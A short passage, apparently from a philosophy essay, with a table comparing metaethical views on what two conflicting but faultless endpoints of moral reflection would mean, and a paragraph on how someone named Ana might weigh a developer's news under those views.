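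| View of moral truth | What two faultless, conflicting endpoints would mean | Does it need a unique endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | At least one is false | No, but reflection must usually lead to the truth if Ana is to rely on it |
| Kantian constructivism | The question has no single answer, or the procedure needs more conditions | Yes, the same one for everyone |
| Humean constructivism, based on initial values | The question has no single answer for Ana | Yes, one for each person |
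| Humean constructivism, based on current values | Each is correct from its own standpoint | No |
| Simple subjectivism | Each is true for Ana while she approves of it | No |

Ana probably doesn't know which of these views is right. If she takes either of the last two seriously, she has some reason to discount the developer's news, but she can ignore it completely only if she is certain the others are false.
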